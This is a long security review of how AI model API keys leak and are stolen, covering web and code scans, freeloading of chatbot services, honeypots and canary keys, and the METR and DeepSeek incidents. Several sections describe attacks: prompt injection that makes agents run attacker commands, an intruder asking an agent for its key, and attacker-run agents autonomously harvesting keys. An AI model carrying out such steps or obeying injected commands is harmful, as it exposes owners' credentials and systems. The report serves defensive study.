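*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent system may copy a pasted key into the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, error messages and any code the model writes. The paper describes possible paths rather than counting real leaks, and Kenney and colleagues work for a company that sells a product to prevent this copying. GitGuardian found evidence of similar copying on programmers' machines. It analysed data that a malicious program called Shai-Hulud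 2 had collected from 6,943 computers, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

Agents may also post keys themselves. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, examined nine days of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found 572 strings that looked like API keys in about 483,000 posts and comments. They didn't test whether the strings worked, and a language model can easily make up a plausible key.

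### Keys on live websites

Demir and colleagues carried out the most careful search of the web. They used the September 2025 edition of HTTP Archive, a project that loads popular websites in full and saves everything the browser receives. Their data covered the landing pages of 11.9 million hostnames under 9.3 million domains. Only 5% of the exposures they found were in a page's initial HTML. The rest were in files that the page loaded afterwards, mostly scripts, so a search of the initial HTML alone would have missed them.

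The team searched these files with TruffleHog, a free program that recognises the formats of over 800 types of credential. For 14 services, they then tested each possible credential by sending the provider a harmless request, such as a lookup of the account it belongs to, and recorded only whether the provider accepted the credential. OpenAI was the only specialist AI company among the 14.

Providers accepted 1,748 of about 2 million candidate keys. For OpenAI, 181 of 1,037 keys worked, and they appeared on 256 sites. About a quarter of the OpenAI keys were in third-party files, such as embedded scripts from another company, the highest share for any service. A site can therefore expose a key that its owner never held.

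Roughly one domain in 1,600 had such an exposure. The true rate is certainly higher, because the search covered only landing pages and tested only 14 of the 557 credential types that TruffleHog reported. Even a single leaked key can be serious. One of the world's most important banks had published cloud credentials that gave full control over several services, including the one that stored its other secrets.

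To find out how long the keys had been public, Demir and colleagues looked for them in nine earlier snapshots going back up to five years. The keys had been public for 12 months on average and 60 at most. That average doesn't describe a typical leak, because a search on one date is more likely to find a leak that lasts for years than one that lasts a week, and it includes only keys that nobody has revoked. But the leaks it found were still going on, so their final length would be greater.

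### What owners did when told

Demir and colleagues emailed the affected sites and companies and reached about 71% of them. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys on the sites fell from 1,405 to 706. OpenAI keys fell fastest, by 71%. The study had no comparison group of uninformed owners, but normally only about 10% of keys disappeared in the first month after exposure, so the emails very probably caused most of the drop.

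Taking a key off a page doesn't disable it, however, so anyone who copied it earlier can still use it. In the same two weeks, the number of keys that providers still accepted fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. (This count starts lower than the other, probably because three providers blocked the researchers' checks.) Owners may have thought that removing a key was enough, or feared that disabling it would break other programs that used it.

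After 172 days, 660 keys still worked, 56% of the original number. By then, the number of keys visible on the sites had risen again, to 1,019. Demir and colleagues attribute this to accidental re-exposure, which is likely if an owner deletes a key from the published bundle but doesn't change the build settings. Some of the 1,019 keys may have been inactive and therefore no longer a risk.

Forty owners explained how the leak had happened. Several believed their key was safe to publish because it could only read public data, but some of them were wrong. One firmware developer said a GitHub key was limited to reading public code, then checked and found that it gave full access. Another developer had scrambled the keys so that scanning tools wouldn't flag them. Any browser that can use such a key can also unscramble it, so scrambling hides the leak mainly from people who might have reported it.

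### Keys in public code

GitGuardian monitors public commits on GitHub, the saved changes that make up a project's history. In 2025 it found 28,649,024 new secrets, including API keys, passwords, private keys and database logins, 34% more than in 2024. AI services accounted for 1,275,105 of these secrets, up 81%, and about 113,000 of those were keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek.

Public commits grew by 43%, so there were slightly fewer secrets per commit than the year before, and the overall rise doesn't mean that programmers became more careless. Leaked keys for AI services grew much faster than commits, but some of that growth may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. It also reprocessed its data back to 2021 with a better filter for false alarms, which makes the years easier to compare. However, a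 type of key that had no detector in 2024 could still show up as growth.

AI coding tools may have contributed too. Across 2025, 3.2% of the commits that named Anthropic's Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all commits. GitGuardian's monthly figures suggest that the gap had closed by the end of the year. The rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. The yearly 3.2% is higher than even the peak month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two differently.

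In January 2026 GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked. Like the owners whom Demir and colleagues contacted, many organisations apparently find it hard to replace a key that several systems depend on.

Counts of secrets in public code also miss those exposed inside companies. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the internal incidents, 28% occurred entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as the chat service Slack and the task tracker Jira. The public can't read these secrets, but an employee, a contractor or an intruder with one stolen login often can.

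### Why a matching string isn't proof of theft

A detector only finds text that looks like a key, and that text may be an example from a manual or an unrelated identifier. Even a real key is useless to a stranger if the owner has revoked it or if it gives access to nothing of value. The searches differ in how many of these possibilities they ruled out.

| Search | Matches | What further checks found |
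|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues, all 14 services | About 2 million strings | 1,748 keys that worked |
| Demir and colleagues, OpenAI only | 1,037 strings | 181 keys that worked |
| GitGuardian, MCP configuration files | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 that worked |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, chats with code | 1,380 conversations | 111 with real secrets |
| Zhang and colleagues, Moltbook | 572 strings | Not checked |

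A low success rate can have different causes. In the search of live websites, 98% of the discarded candidates were strings that had never been keys, such as tracking codes and file fingerprints, which matched one broad pattern for GitHub keys. OpenAI's format is distinctive, so most of the 856 OpenAI candidates that failed were probably real keys that had been revoked.

Software that filters out false matches can also do worse in practice than in testing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a program to separate real secrets from placeholders, and it was right 99.7% of the time on artificial examples. It then flagged 209 of the 1,380 conversations as containing real secrets, but a manual check confirmed only 111.

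GitGuardian's count of 1,275,105 leaked AI credentials includes some that may not work. When a credential's format is distinctive enough, GitGuardian counts a match without checking with the provider that it works. For detectors more prone to false alarms, it counts a secret only if it worked when it first appeared. A secret that nobody has confirmed as working can still be dangerous. GitGuardian has no automatic test for 46% of the secrets it rates as critical, such as passwords to private systems. It also estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access to little of importance.

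None of these searches measured abuse. A provider's reply shows that a stranger could use a key, but only the owner's or the provider's records can show whether one has. Researchers can, however, plant their own keys and time how soon someone tries them.

### Google keys that became Gemini keys

The access a key gives may also change after its owner has published it. For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps weren't secrets. This was reasonable, because a web page that displays a Google map has to include the key, which mostly identified the customer for billing. But Google's Gemini models accept the same keys. In February 2026, Leon described the consequences in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, written for Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog.

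Suppose a developer creates a key for Maps and puts it on a public page, following Google's instructions. Later, a colleague switches on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, the unit in which a customer groups services and keys. The key on the page can now also call Gemini, though nobody has edited the page or the key. Willison (2026) argues in a blog post that this order of events makes it privilege escalation, in which a credential gains rights it wasn't supposed to have, rather than a customer's misconfiguration. That seems right, since each step was sensible at the time.

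Leon searched millions of websites and found 2,863 such keys that worked with Gemini (Tech Newsday, *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*, 2026). A stranger with one of them could read files that the customer had uploaded to Gemini, read cached data and run the model at the customer's expense. Some of the keys were Google's own. Leon showed that the keys worked, but not that anyone had misused them or that every project held private files. The true number is probably higher, because Leon searched saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and Demir and colleagues found that such copies miss most keys that scripts load later.

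Google at first dismissed Truffle Security's report, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*. It acknowledged the problem and started work on a fix during the 90 days that Truffle Security allowed before publication, and by early March it had also introduced measures to block leaked keys. Blocking stops misuse of the leaked keys that Google knows about, but it doesn't separate the rights of a Maps key from those of a Gemini key. Customers can do that themselves by limiting each key to the services it needs.

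In the same month as Leon's post, a Google customer faced a bill of $82,314 for Gemini use after someone stole its key. Nobody has established how the thief got the key, so the case may not be an example of what Leon found. The key could have come from a web page, but it could equally have come from published code, a log or an infected computer.

### Apps that strangers use as free models

Outsiders can also get model access without stealing a key, by using an application that offers it free. A program can imitate the requests that a chatbot's web page sends to the company's server, collect the answers and pass them to other software through an API. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "LLM service freeloading" when it breaks the provider's conditions. One project it cites turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain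 Chipotle into a model for coding tools.

The program first obtains an anonymous session or a free account with the service. It then rewrites each incoming request to look like one from the service's web page, sends it, and converts the answer into the standard format that other software expects. Some programs keep several accounts and switch when one reaches its free limit.

The failure is in authorisation. The server correctly authenticates a free account or a permitted anonymous visitor, but it can't detect that the account or visitor is relaying requests for an unknown number of other people and programs. Replacing a key wouldn't help, because none has leaked.

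Hou and colleagues searched GitHub for software that draws model access from other services and traced how its code obtained answers. They found 513 projects that used 64 services through 1,588 separate routes. DeepSeek's web chatbot was the most common source, with 105 projects, followed by Google's Gemini with 86. In 83% of the routes, the program sent requests directly, without opening a browser or the provider's own app. About 19% could choose or rotate between accounts. The study gives no vulnerability rate because it didn't test which services were vulnerable.

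The researchers manually checked the 510 projects that their automated search had accepted and found only three errors, so the classification is reliable for those projects. They also checked 100 of the rejected projects and found two that belonged in the set. If that rate holds for all the rejected projects, the search missed about 90 more. It also did not cover projects outside GitHub.

Hou and colleagues measured neither the number of requests nor the cost to providers, so it is harder to tell how much free access people take this way. Projects created in 2026 make up 93% of the total, which suggests rapid growth, but a GitHub page is free to create and many contained copied code. Half of the projects had at most one star, GitHub's form of bookmark, while the ten most popular had 89% of all stars, so a few projects probably account for most of the use. Hou and colleagues cite the payment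 company Stripe, which suspected abuse of multiple accounts in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at the AI companies it analysed. Some people who collect free accounts this way resell the access.

Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the methods these projects use, such as automated access, sharing accounts or passing the service on to others. The projects' existence shows that these terms don't stop a program from sending requests, but they do give the provider grounds to close an account.

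The study recommends clearer terms and server checks when someone queries the model, including whether the account is entitled to free use. It also advises providers to limit the reuse of login credentials and to look for coordinated use across accounts. The researchers reported the projects to GitHub and notified the providers, but didn't test any of these fixes. Looking for coordinated use is the most relevant fix for pooled access, because each account can stay within its limit while the operator takes hundreds of people's free allowances.

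## Decoy servers and planted keys

To find out whether anyone misuses open model servers and leaked keys, researchers set up targets of their own and record what visitors do.

A honeypot is a decoy server with no real users. It might answer on Ollama's usual port, return the greeting and list of models that a scanner expects, and record every request. On a real server, the hardest part of spotting misuse is separating it from normal traffic. A honeypot has no normal traffic, so every request comes from an outsider who went looking for servers, though not necessarily a criminal.

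The designer of a honeypot has to decide how much to let a visitor do. A simple honeypot returns prepared text. It is cheap and safe to run, but a visitor who asks a few questions may notice that it is fake. A more realistic one runs the real software, so an attacker can break in and the researcher can watch what the attacker does. The researcher then has to keep the attacker from using the machine against other people.

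A canary credential is a planted key with no real use. The researcher gives it no rights and leaves it where a thief would look, such as in a settings file on a decoy web server. When a thief tries the key, the cloud provider refuses the request and records the time, the sender's address and the attempted action, and the researcher gets an alert. If the decoy gives every visitor a different key, the researcher can match each use to a theft even when the thief uses another machine.

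### From scanning to resale

Between December 2025 and January 2026, a honeypot run by Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions by imitating common mistakes in setting up AI services. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) gives an average of 972 sessions a day, which implies 36 days of recording. Cohen and Fogel's longer report gives 40 days, which would make the average 875.

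Cohen and Fogel infer a three-part supply chain. Scanners list exposed model servers. Other machines then check the servers by trying placeholder keys like those developers use in testing, requesting the list of models and assessing the quality of the answers. Finally, a website called silver.inc sells access to models from over 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. The checks came from the same block of internet addresses as the website, which suggests a connection. But the block belongs to a hosting company with thousands of abuse complaints, so unrelated criminals may well use it too. The checks followed public scans by two to eight hours on average. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the operation could be reading the results of search engines such as Shodan or running its own scanners. The link from checking to resale is the least certain.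 A researcher could have tested it by buying access from the website and watching for the request to arrive at the honeypot, but Cohen and Fogel report no such purchase.

Not all 35,000 sessions belong to this operation. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign to find MCP servers, and Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between the two.

Another company, GreyNoise, recorded similar checks in the same weeks. According to the newsletter post *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, two addresses sent requests to more than 73 model endpoints in the formats used by OpenAI and Google. The post reproduces the test prompts of an attacker hunting for such servers. Among other things, the attacker asked the model what it was and how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a puzzle that older models often got wrong. A short question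 like this uses few tokens and helps to tell an expensive model from a small one. Attacks on known software flaws had previously come from the same two addresses, so the addresses probably didn't belong to researchers.

### What attackers do after they get in

For 90 days the security company Wiz ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama and other AI programs. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who knew these programs well.

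Some attackers used a fail-open fault in LiteLLM's MCP functions. When the gateway failed to validate a token, it treated the sender as a user with no restrictions, so any token worked, even a single letter. These attackers sent one-letter tokens to the honeypots and asked for the list of models.

Others abused a feature that lets users test a new MCP server before saving its settings. The gateway starts local MCP servers itself, and affected versions ran whatever command the settings contained. The attackers' command installed a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a valid MCP handshake, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running in memory, which left little evidence on the disk.

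The attackers also wanted keys. On LiteLLM honeypots, they read the gateway's master key from the running program because it wasn't in any file. Microsoft (2026) found a similar theft from the settings in a real LiteLLM gateway's running process. On honeypots with the default master key, attackers asked the model behind the gateway to name itself. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model or move on. On a decoy Flowise server, the security company Sekoia likewise saw an attacker steal the stored credentials and try to misuse the AI agent.

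Wiz also reports prompt injection against several programs, including Flowise and Open WebUI. The attacker tells an AI agent to run a command that looks up a domain name the attacker controls. If the look-up arrives, the attacker knows that the agent can run commands, even if its reply reveals nothing. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. Wiz didn't capture the prompts but reconstructed them from the commands that ran and from published examples. Attackers could have run the same commands through an ordinary software flaw, so the evidence that they ran commands is stronger than the evidence that they used prompt injection.

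Wiz gives no number of sessions or attackers, so its account can't show which of these methods is common. *Proof Over Prediction*, from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoy model servers, gateways and agents placed with several cloud companies. Almost 3,000 targeted one LiteLLM feature, which checks whether the gateway can connect to a provider by sending a request with the provider's key attached. If an attacker can choose the address, the gateway sends the key to the attacker. LiteLLM had tried to fix this flaw, but attackers could get round the fix, and several later releases were still vulnerable.

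### How soon attackers use a new flaw

On 10 April 2026, researchers disclosed CVE-2026-40217, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a LiteLLM gateway. Zenity's decoys recorded attempts to exploit it within five days. Over six weeks, these grew from simple probes into attempts to run operating-system commands.

According to Zenity's press text in Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure*, the attempts started on the day the patch was released. Both statements can be true if the patch came a few days after the disclosure. In that case, owners had no time to update before the attacks started. On either account, a company that installs updates once a month would have been vulnerable for weeks.

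Attackers can be this fast partly because most of these programs are open source. Fixes are public, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Wiz says attackers often do this before the flaw has an entry in the public catalogue. Attackers may also learn of a flaw before there is a public fix. Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, says Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit flaws in the programming language PHP on 17 October 2026, four days before the flaws were disclosed.

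A decoy's first recorded attempt is only the latest date by which attacks can have begun. Attackers may have reached other machines earlier.

### Open models that direct attacks on others

An attacker can also use an open model server without breaking into anything. AI agents need a model to choose their next step, and an attacker can replace the model provider's address in an agent's settings with that of a stranger's open server. ThreatCluster's *Attackers Exploit Exposed AI Endpoints for Offensive Operations* (2026) summarises three such campaigns that Zenity observed between March and May 2026, involving Ollama and LiteLLM endpoints.

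In one session, the attacker set up Strix, an AI agent for testing security, and directed it at a French online shop. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. The session also contained repeated commands to retry, which Zenity takes as a sign that a person was steering the agent. Another group seems to have wanted only free computing. It ran five cooperating agents and used the decoy as a fallback after its paid credits ran out.

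These attackers revealed a lot about themselves because a model keeps no memory between requests. An agent has to resend its instructions, earlier actions and results at each step, and whoever runs the model server can read all of it. One visitor to Zenity's decoy exposed a scanner built to find LiteLLM gateways, along with the scanner's results.

Amazon collected much more of this material. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, some decoys in MadPot, its worldwide honeypot network, posed as model APIs, and attackers' agents used them as their models. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing. Moses reports that the agents' requests included their working memory from real campaigns.

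In one campaign, AI agents searched for exposed gateways and chat programs such as LiteLLM, One API, Dify and Open WebUI, took the provider keys stored in them, tested the keys and put the working ones in a shared pool. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that the campaign then used the stolen keys to run the models that continued the search. The agents mostly got in through ordinary weaknesses: unfinished installations that anyone could claim, admin pages without a login, default passwords, and secrets left in website scripts.

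The agents also graded their finds. Level 1 was a lead, level 2 was a key that made a successful call, and level 3 required a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend. The agents assigned little value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days. This is a little surprising, since many keys still work years after they leak. Perhaps the attackers assumed that someone else had already used up the value of older keys.

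These records are unusual because they describe hundreds of real targets as well as the decoys. However, an agent wrote them, and a language model can record a success that didn't happen. The notes also include failures, which makes them more believable. In a second campaign, agents used deepfake video to try to pass the identity checks of two cryptocurrency exchanges, and the verification company's server rejected every recorded attempt.

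The FBI has confirmed that criminals use ARTEX against real organisations. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes AI-driven campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. The typical signs it lists are quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found credentials.

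### Ten seconds from theft to use

Planted keys are the best way to measure how quickly thieves act. In late summer 2026, a security researcher who publishes as hrbrmstr ran a small group of decoys that served settings files containing canary keys for Amazon's cloud. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) reports that visitors took 53 sets of keys in six days, although the body of the post counts 52.

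On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of keys. Ten seconds after the decoy issued them, the machine made nineteen calls to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. All the calls requested the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family, and Amazon refused them because the keys had no permissions. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took a key and tried one call to the same model, again after ten seconds. hrbrmstr documents the ten-second interval only for these two thefts, although the post's summary implies that it happened after every theft.

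The thief's program looked for keys in the places where AI tools store them. It requested the settings files of Claude Desktop and the coding tools Cursor and Aider, as well as credential files for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also sent its requests under the names of well-known AI companies' web crawlers, probably to get past filters that let those crawlers in.

The calls were most likely tests of whether the keys worked, because they requested the smallest model, which few people would choose for its abilities. The thief may have wanted to sell working keys, use them, or find out what else they gave access to. The experiment can't show which, because a key without permissions fails at the first attempt.

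A separate operator made 34 calls in one second to Amazon's email and messaging services. One request in each burst succeeded, and it only looked up which account the key belonged to. A thief can tell from the result that a key is genuine, even if the key can't do anything else.

In May 2026, CyberDesserts planted Amazon keys on decoy AI systems for five days (*Compromised in 90 seconds*, 2026). Six operators took keys, and most of the keys were in use in under 90 seconds. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes Amazon's decoy MCP server, which had a tool that appeared to return cloud credentials. A visitor chose that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions and had tested the credentials within ten seconds. Amazon concluded that the visitor was an AI agent with almost no human help, but the speed of the choice doesn't prove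 that, since an ordinary script that searches for the word "credentials" would be at least as fast.

### What this means for a person who revokes keys

Amazon's visitor carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. At that pace, a thief would complete some 70 actions even if an administrator received an alert at the key's first use and revoked the key ten minutes later, which would be an excellent response. The visitor's actions included setting up scheduled jobs, which can keep an intruder's access alive, and listing storage and user accounts.

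In a real intrusion in November 2025, Sysdig, another security company, saw an attacker use cloud keys found in public storage to gain full administrator rights in under ten minutes. An attacker with those rights no longer depends on the original keys, so revoking them doesn't end the attacker's access.

Most organisations are far slower than this administrator. If a company replaces its keys every night and one leaks at nine in the morning, a thief can use it until that night. Most of the keys that Demir and colleagues reported to website owners still worked two weeks later.

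A person therefore can't prevent the first use of a stolen key and may not be able to prevent serious harm. Narrow rights, a spending cap, or a rule that the key works only from certain machines can limit the harm in the first minutes, but only if they are in place before the theft. A short lifetime helps less than it might seem, because a key that expires after an hour can still give a thief almost the full hour. Software can revoke keys much faster than people can. An owner could plant a canary beside the real keys and have any use of it automatically revoke them all, although a thief who tries a real key first would still get some use out of it.

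Revoking a leaked key by hand can still help, because an owner who finds the key before a thief does can prevent the theft. The ten seconds start when a thief takes the key, and the experiments don't measure how long a leaked key goes unnoticed before that.

### What decoys can't show

Session counts are the numbers most often quoted from honeypot studies, and they say very little about how many attackers there are.

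| Decoys run by | What the number counts | Number | Known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar Security | Attack sessions in 36 to 40 days | About 35,000 | Not given |
| GreyNoise | Sessions in 11 days | 80,469 | 2 addresses |
| Zenity | Requests using the April LiteLLM flaw, in six weeks | Nearly 600 | 8 addresses |
| Zenity | Attempts on LiteLLM's connection check | Almost 3,000 | More than 20 addresses |
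| hrbrmstr | Sets of keys taken in six days | 52 or 53 | At least 6 rented machines |

GreyNoise's two addresses produced more than twice as many sessions as Pillar Security recorded in total. A program that tries 73 models may count as one session or 73, depending on how the researcher groups its requests. Counting addresses is also an unreliable way to count people, because one attacker can rent twenty machines. In the key experiment, hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether the machines belonged to one person or to several people with the same tools.

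Many visitors to decoy servers aren't attackers. Futurum Group's *AWS MadPot Honeypot Thwarts Cyberattacks from Nation-State Actors* gives older figures of about 100 million interactions a day across Amazon's decoys, of which Amazon judged about 500,000 (0.5%) malicious. Researchers who scan for open model servers also reach honeypots. In a honeypot's log, Marr's "Hello" and Cisco's simple sum would look much like a reseller checking whether a server works.

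For the same reason, growth figures can mislead. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that attempted attacks on AI systems rose by about 800% in six months across MadPot. But a decoy network records more attacks on AI software when it adds decoys that imitate such software, so the percentage means little without the number of those decoys at each date.

Decoys may also attract unusual traffic. A honeypot with several weak services and a file of cloud keys is more tempting than most real servers, so automated theft will be over-represented in its traffic. Careful attackers may stay away, since they can screen out suspected honeypots by counting services, as Censys did. This evidence is unlikely to include the methods of attackers who choose one company and study it for weeks.

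The largest gap in the evidence from decoys is how often attackers break into real servers. A decoy is open or vulnerable on purpose, so a break-in there doesn't show the rate elsewhere. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many real servers have the same weakness and what share of them attackers reach, and a decoy can't provide either number. Wiz advises companies to treat any AI service on the internet without a login as already compromised. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate, but Wiz's honeypots don't show that most such services have been broken into.

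Most of the organisations behind these studies have a commercial interest in the subject. Pillar Security, Wiz, Zenity, GreyNoise, Sysdig and Sekoia sell security products or services, Zenity builds its detection rules from the attacks it records, and Amazon sells the cloud services that many of the thieves were trying to use. They are unlikely to have invented the attacks, since separate teams with separate decoys found the same interest in provider keys and free model use. Commercial interest is more likely to affect how they present the results. For example, Pillar Security's report attributes its 35,000 sessions to "three coordinated threat actors", although by its own account many of those sessions came from the MCP campaign, which it couldn't connect to the others.

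## Incident reports: exposed dashboards, databases and admin pages

Decoy systems record what attackers do, but they have no staff who might overlook an attack and no real data to lose. Evidence about missed attacks and data loss therefore comes from incident reports on working systems, written by the organisation that ran the system or by the outsider who found the fault.

The most detailed account of a stolen model key comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sometimes before their release. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents from that spring and called both near-misses.

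### The stolen key at METR

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon. The researcher controlled them from a web dashboard that was deliberately exposed to the internet, behind a Google login. The machine also held an API key for METR's general account, which gives access to publicly available models. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code from instructions in plain language.

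The code contained a fail-open fault that silently disabled the login and left the dashboard open to everyone for several days. METR hasn't published the exact fault. In one common version, a program that can't find its login settings at startup runs without a login. MITRE lists continuing after a failed startup as one form of failing open. The researcher could easily have missed the change, since the dashboard would look normal to someone who expected to have access.

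METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard through Certificate Transparency logs, by looking for new websites with words about language models or agents in their names. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is consistent with the findings of *Uninvited Guests*, for which Kondracki and colleagues obtained 4,657 certificates over ten weeks and drew 1.5 million web requests. Some of the names on the certificates contained a famous brand, some a term from website administration, and some just a fruit, vegetable or colour. More than twice as many IP addresses tried to log in to services under the administrative names as under the brand names, so some automated visitors evidently choose their targets by the words in the name.

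New websites are also often unfinished when they first appear in the logs. In *Ready or Not, Here I Come*, Kondracki, Ferdman and Nikiforakis examined 548,238 new sites in the summer of 2022, once as soon as each was logged and three more times over the following week. Just over a third (200,421) became more secure during that week. Some of those may only have moved to a different server, but many owners were probably still setting up their protection. METR's researcher had set up a login before the attack, but it failed, so finishing the setup before requesting a certificate would not necessarily have helped.

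Once inside, the attacker asked an agent for its API key and got it. An agent that can run commands on a machine can usually read the settings stored there, and this one could not distinguish a stranger from the researcher once the login no longer identified users. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the machine directly, so that they could return without using the dashboard.

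Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to run public models. This would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices, or roughly $28,600 a day. METR didn't pay because the model developer had provided the credits for free, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* treats the sum as commercial value, not a direct loss. The developer still had to supply the computing power. METR doesn't say why the attacker wanted so much of it, although there is a market for stolen model access.

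### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

Because the credits were free, no bill alerted METR to the theft and no budget ran out. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Heavy use didn't look suspicious either, because METR regularly runs large evaluations. Its staff were also used to odd error messages from models still in testing, including false warnings that they had sent too many requests. Not every user of its internal usage dashboard could see the data on requests that exceeded the limit. METR traced the theft only after recognising that a large rise in usage didn't come from any evaluation.

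METR had strong controls on its own systems, which it described publicly on 17 February, about a month before the theft (METR, 2026). Staff logged in with a phishing-resistant method, mostly from approved devices, and an internal proxy checked a token on every request to a model. Software collected logs from most platforms and looked for signs of a break-in. But none of these controls covered the copy of the key on the researcher's personal server or the attacker who took it.

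Restricting access by sensitivity was one precaution that did work. METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels, and this researcher had no access to the upper two. A key from the third level could have given the attacker unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

METR revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and kept a copy of it for analysis, replaced every credential on it, and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also informed the AI company. Calif, a security consultancy that works for METR, independently confirmed METR's findings. METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on other people's machines, introduced a security review for apps that researchers want to publish, and reduced the number of false alarms.

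The first missing control was a login that denied everyone access when it failed. After that, a spending limit on the key would have reduced the loss most. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and these would have helped almost as much if someone had acted on them promptly. If the attacker's use was spread evenly over the three weeks, revoking the key after one day would have prevented about 95% of that use.

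### METR's public viewer

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have wanted access to frontier models. According to METR, they relied heavily on AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. They tried passwords against its login services, requested OAuth tokens, scanned each new service and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins.

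Around the same time, METR accidentally made public a function that accepted database queries. The function supported the web viewer where METR publishes transcripts of what AI agents did during its evaluations. It could read data but not change it, and by default it returned only published results, but a bug allowed a visitor to bypass that restriction and reach unpublished ones.

Even then, a visitor should have found nothing very sensitive, because METR intended this database only for results from public models. But METR had accidentally loaded some third-level records too, the level that covers output from private models and output that includes hidden reasoning. It doesn't explain how this happened.

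An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the function offline and paid the researcher a reward.

The hackers had reached the same function before METR knew about their campaign. METR describes this in its introduction as an unsuccessful attempt to access internal data, but in its detailed account it says they probed the function in passing. METR believes the hackers never found the bug. To take the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find it, work out which records mattered and download them, all without causing an error message.

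This is a good argument against attackers who use automated guessing, which normally produces many failed queries, but it depends on how much METR was recording at the time. METR has since extended its logging of database queries, so the earlier records were presumably less complete than it wanted.

METR was also lucky. When it learned of the campaign, it switched off nearly all its public services, including the faulty function. A few days later it switched the function back on, still unaware of the bug, but the attackers didn't try it again.

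The database itself did not restrict what the viewer could read. If the viewer's database account had been able to read only published results, a bug in the query function would have exposed nothing new. Storing the sensitive transcripts elsewhere would have limited the damage even without that restriction. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a fault in a public application can't give access to internal data.

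### The open database at DeepSeek

In late January 2025, DeepSeek's free assistant overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. That same week, Wiz reported finding one of DeepSeek's databases open on the internet.

Wiz's researchers started by listing DeepSeek's public web addresses, of which there were about 30. Most led to pages meant for the public, such as the chatbot and the API documentation. The researchers then tried ports other than the two that websites normally use. Within minutes they reached a database that let anyone run queries without logging in.

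One table in DeepSeek's exposed database held over a million log entries, dating from 6 January onwards. They included users' chats, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. This made the database a much more valuable target than a debugging log needs to be, because developers rarely need a user's words or a working key to find out why a request failed.

Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing the database's contents, although its researchers must have looked at some entries to describe them. It also says a visitor had full control of the database and, depending on the settings, might have been able to read passwords and files from the server. Wiz didn't test this, so it isn't publicly known whether it would have worked.

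Wiz didn't know whom to contact about the exposed database, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Nobody replied, but the database was closed within half an hour. In the Reuters story *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, Satter quotes Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, as saying it took less than an hour. Luttwak also thought that others had probably found the database, because it was so easy to find.

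No public evidence shows that anyone except Wiz read the data, though it is reasonable to guess that others did. DeepSeek could know if it kept records of connections, but it didn't immediately respond to Reuters. It is also unknown how long the data was exposed. The oldest entry shows only how far back the logs went, and outsiders may have first been able to connect before or after that date.

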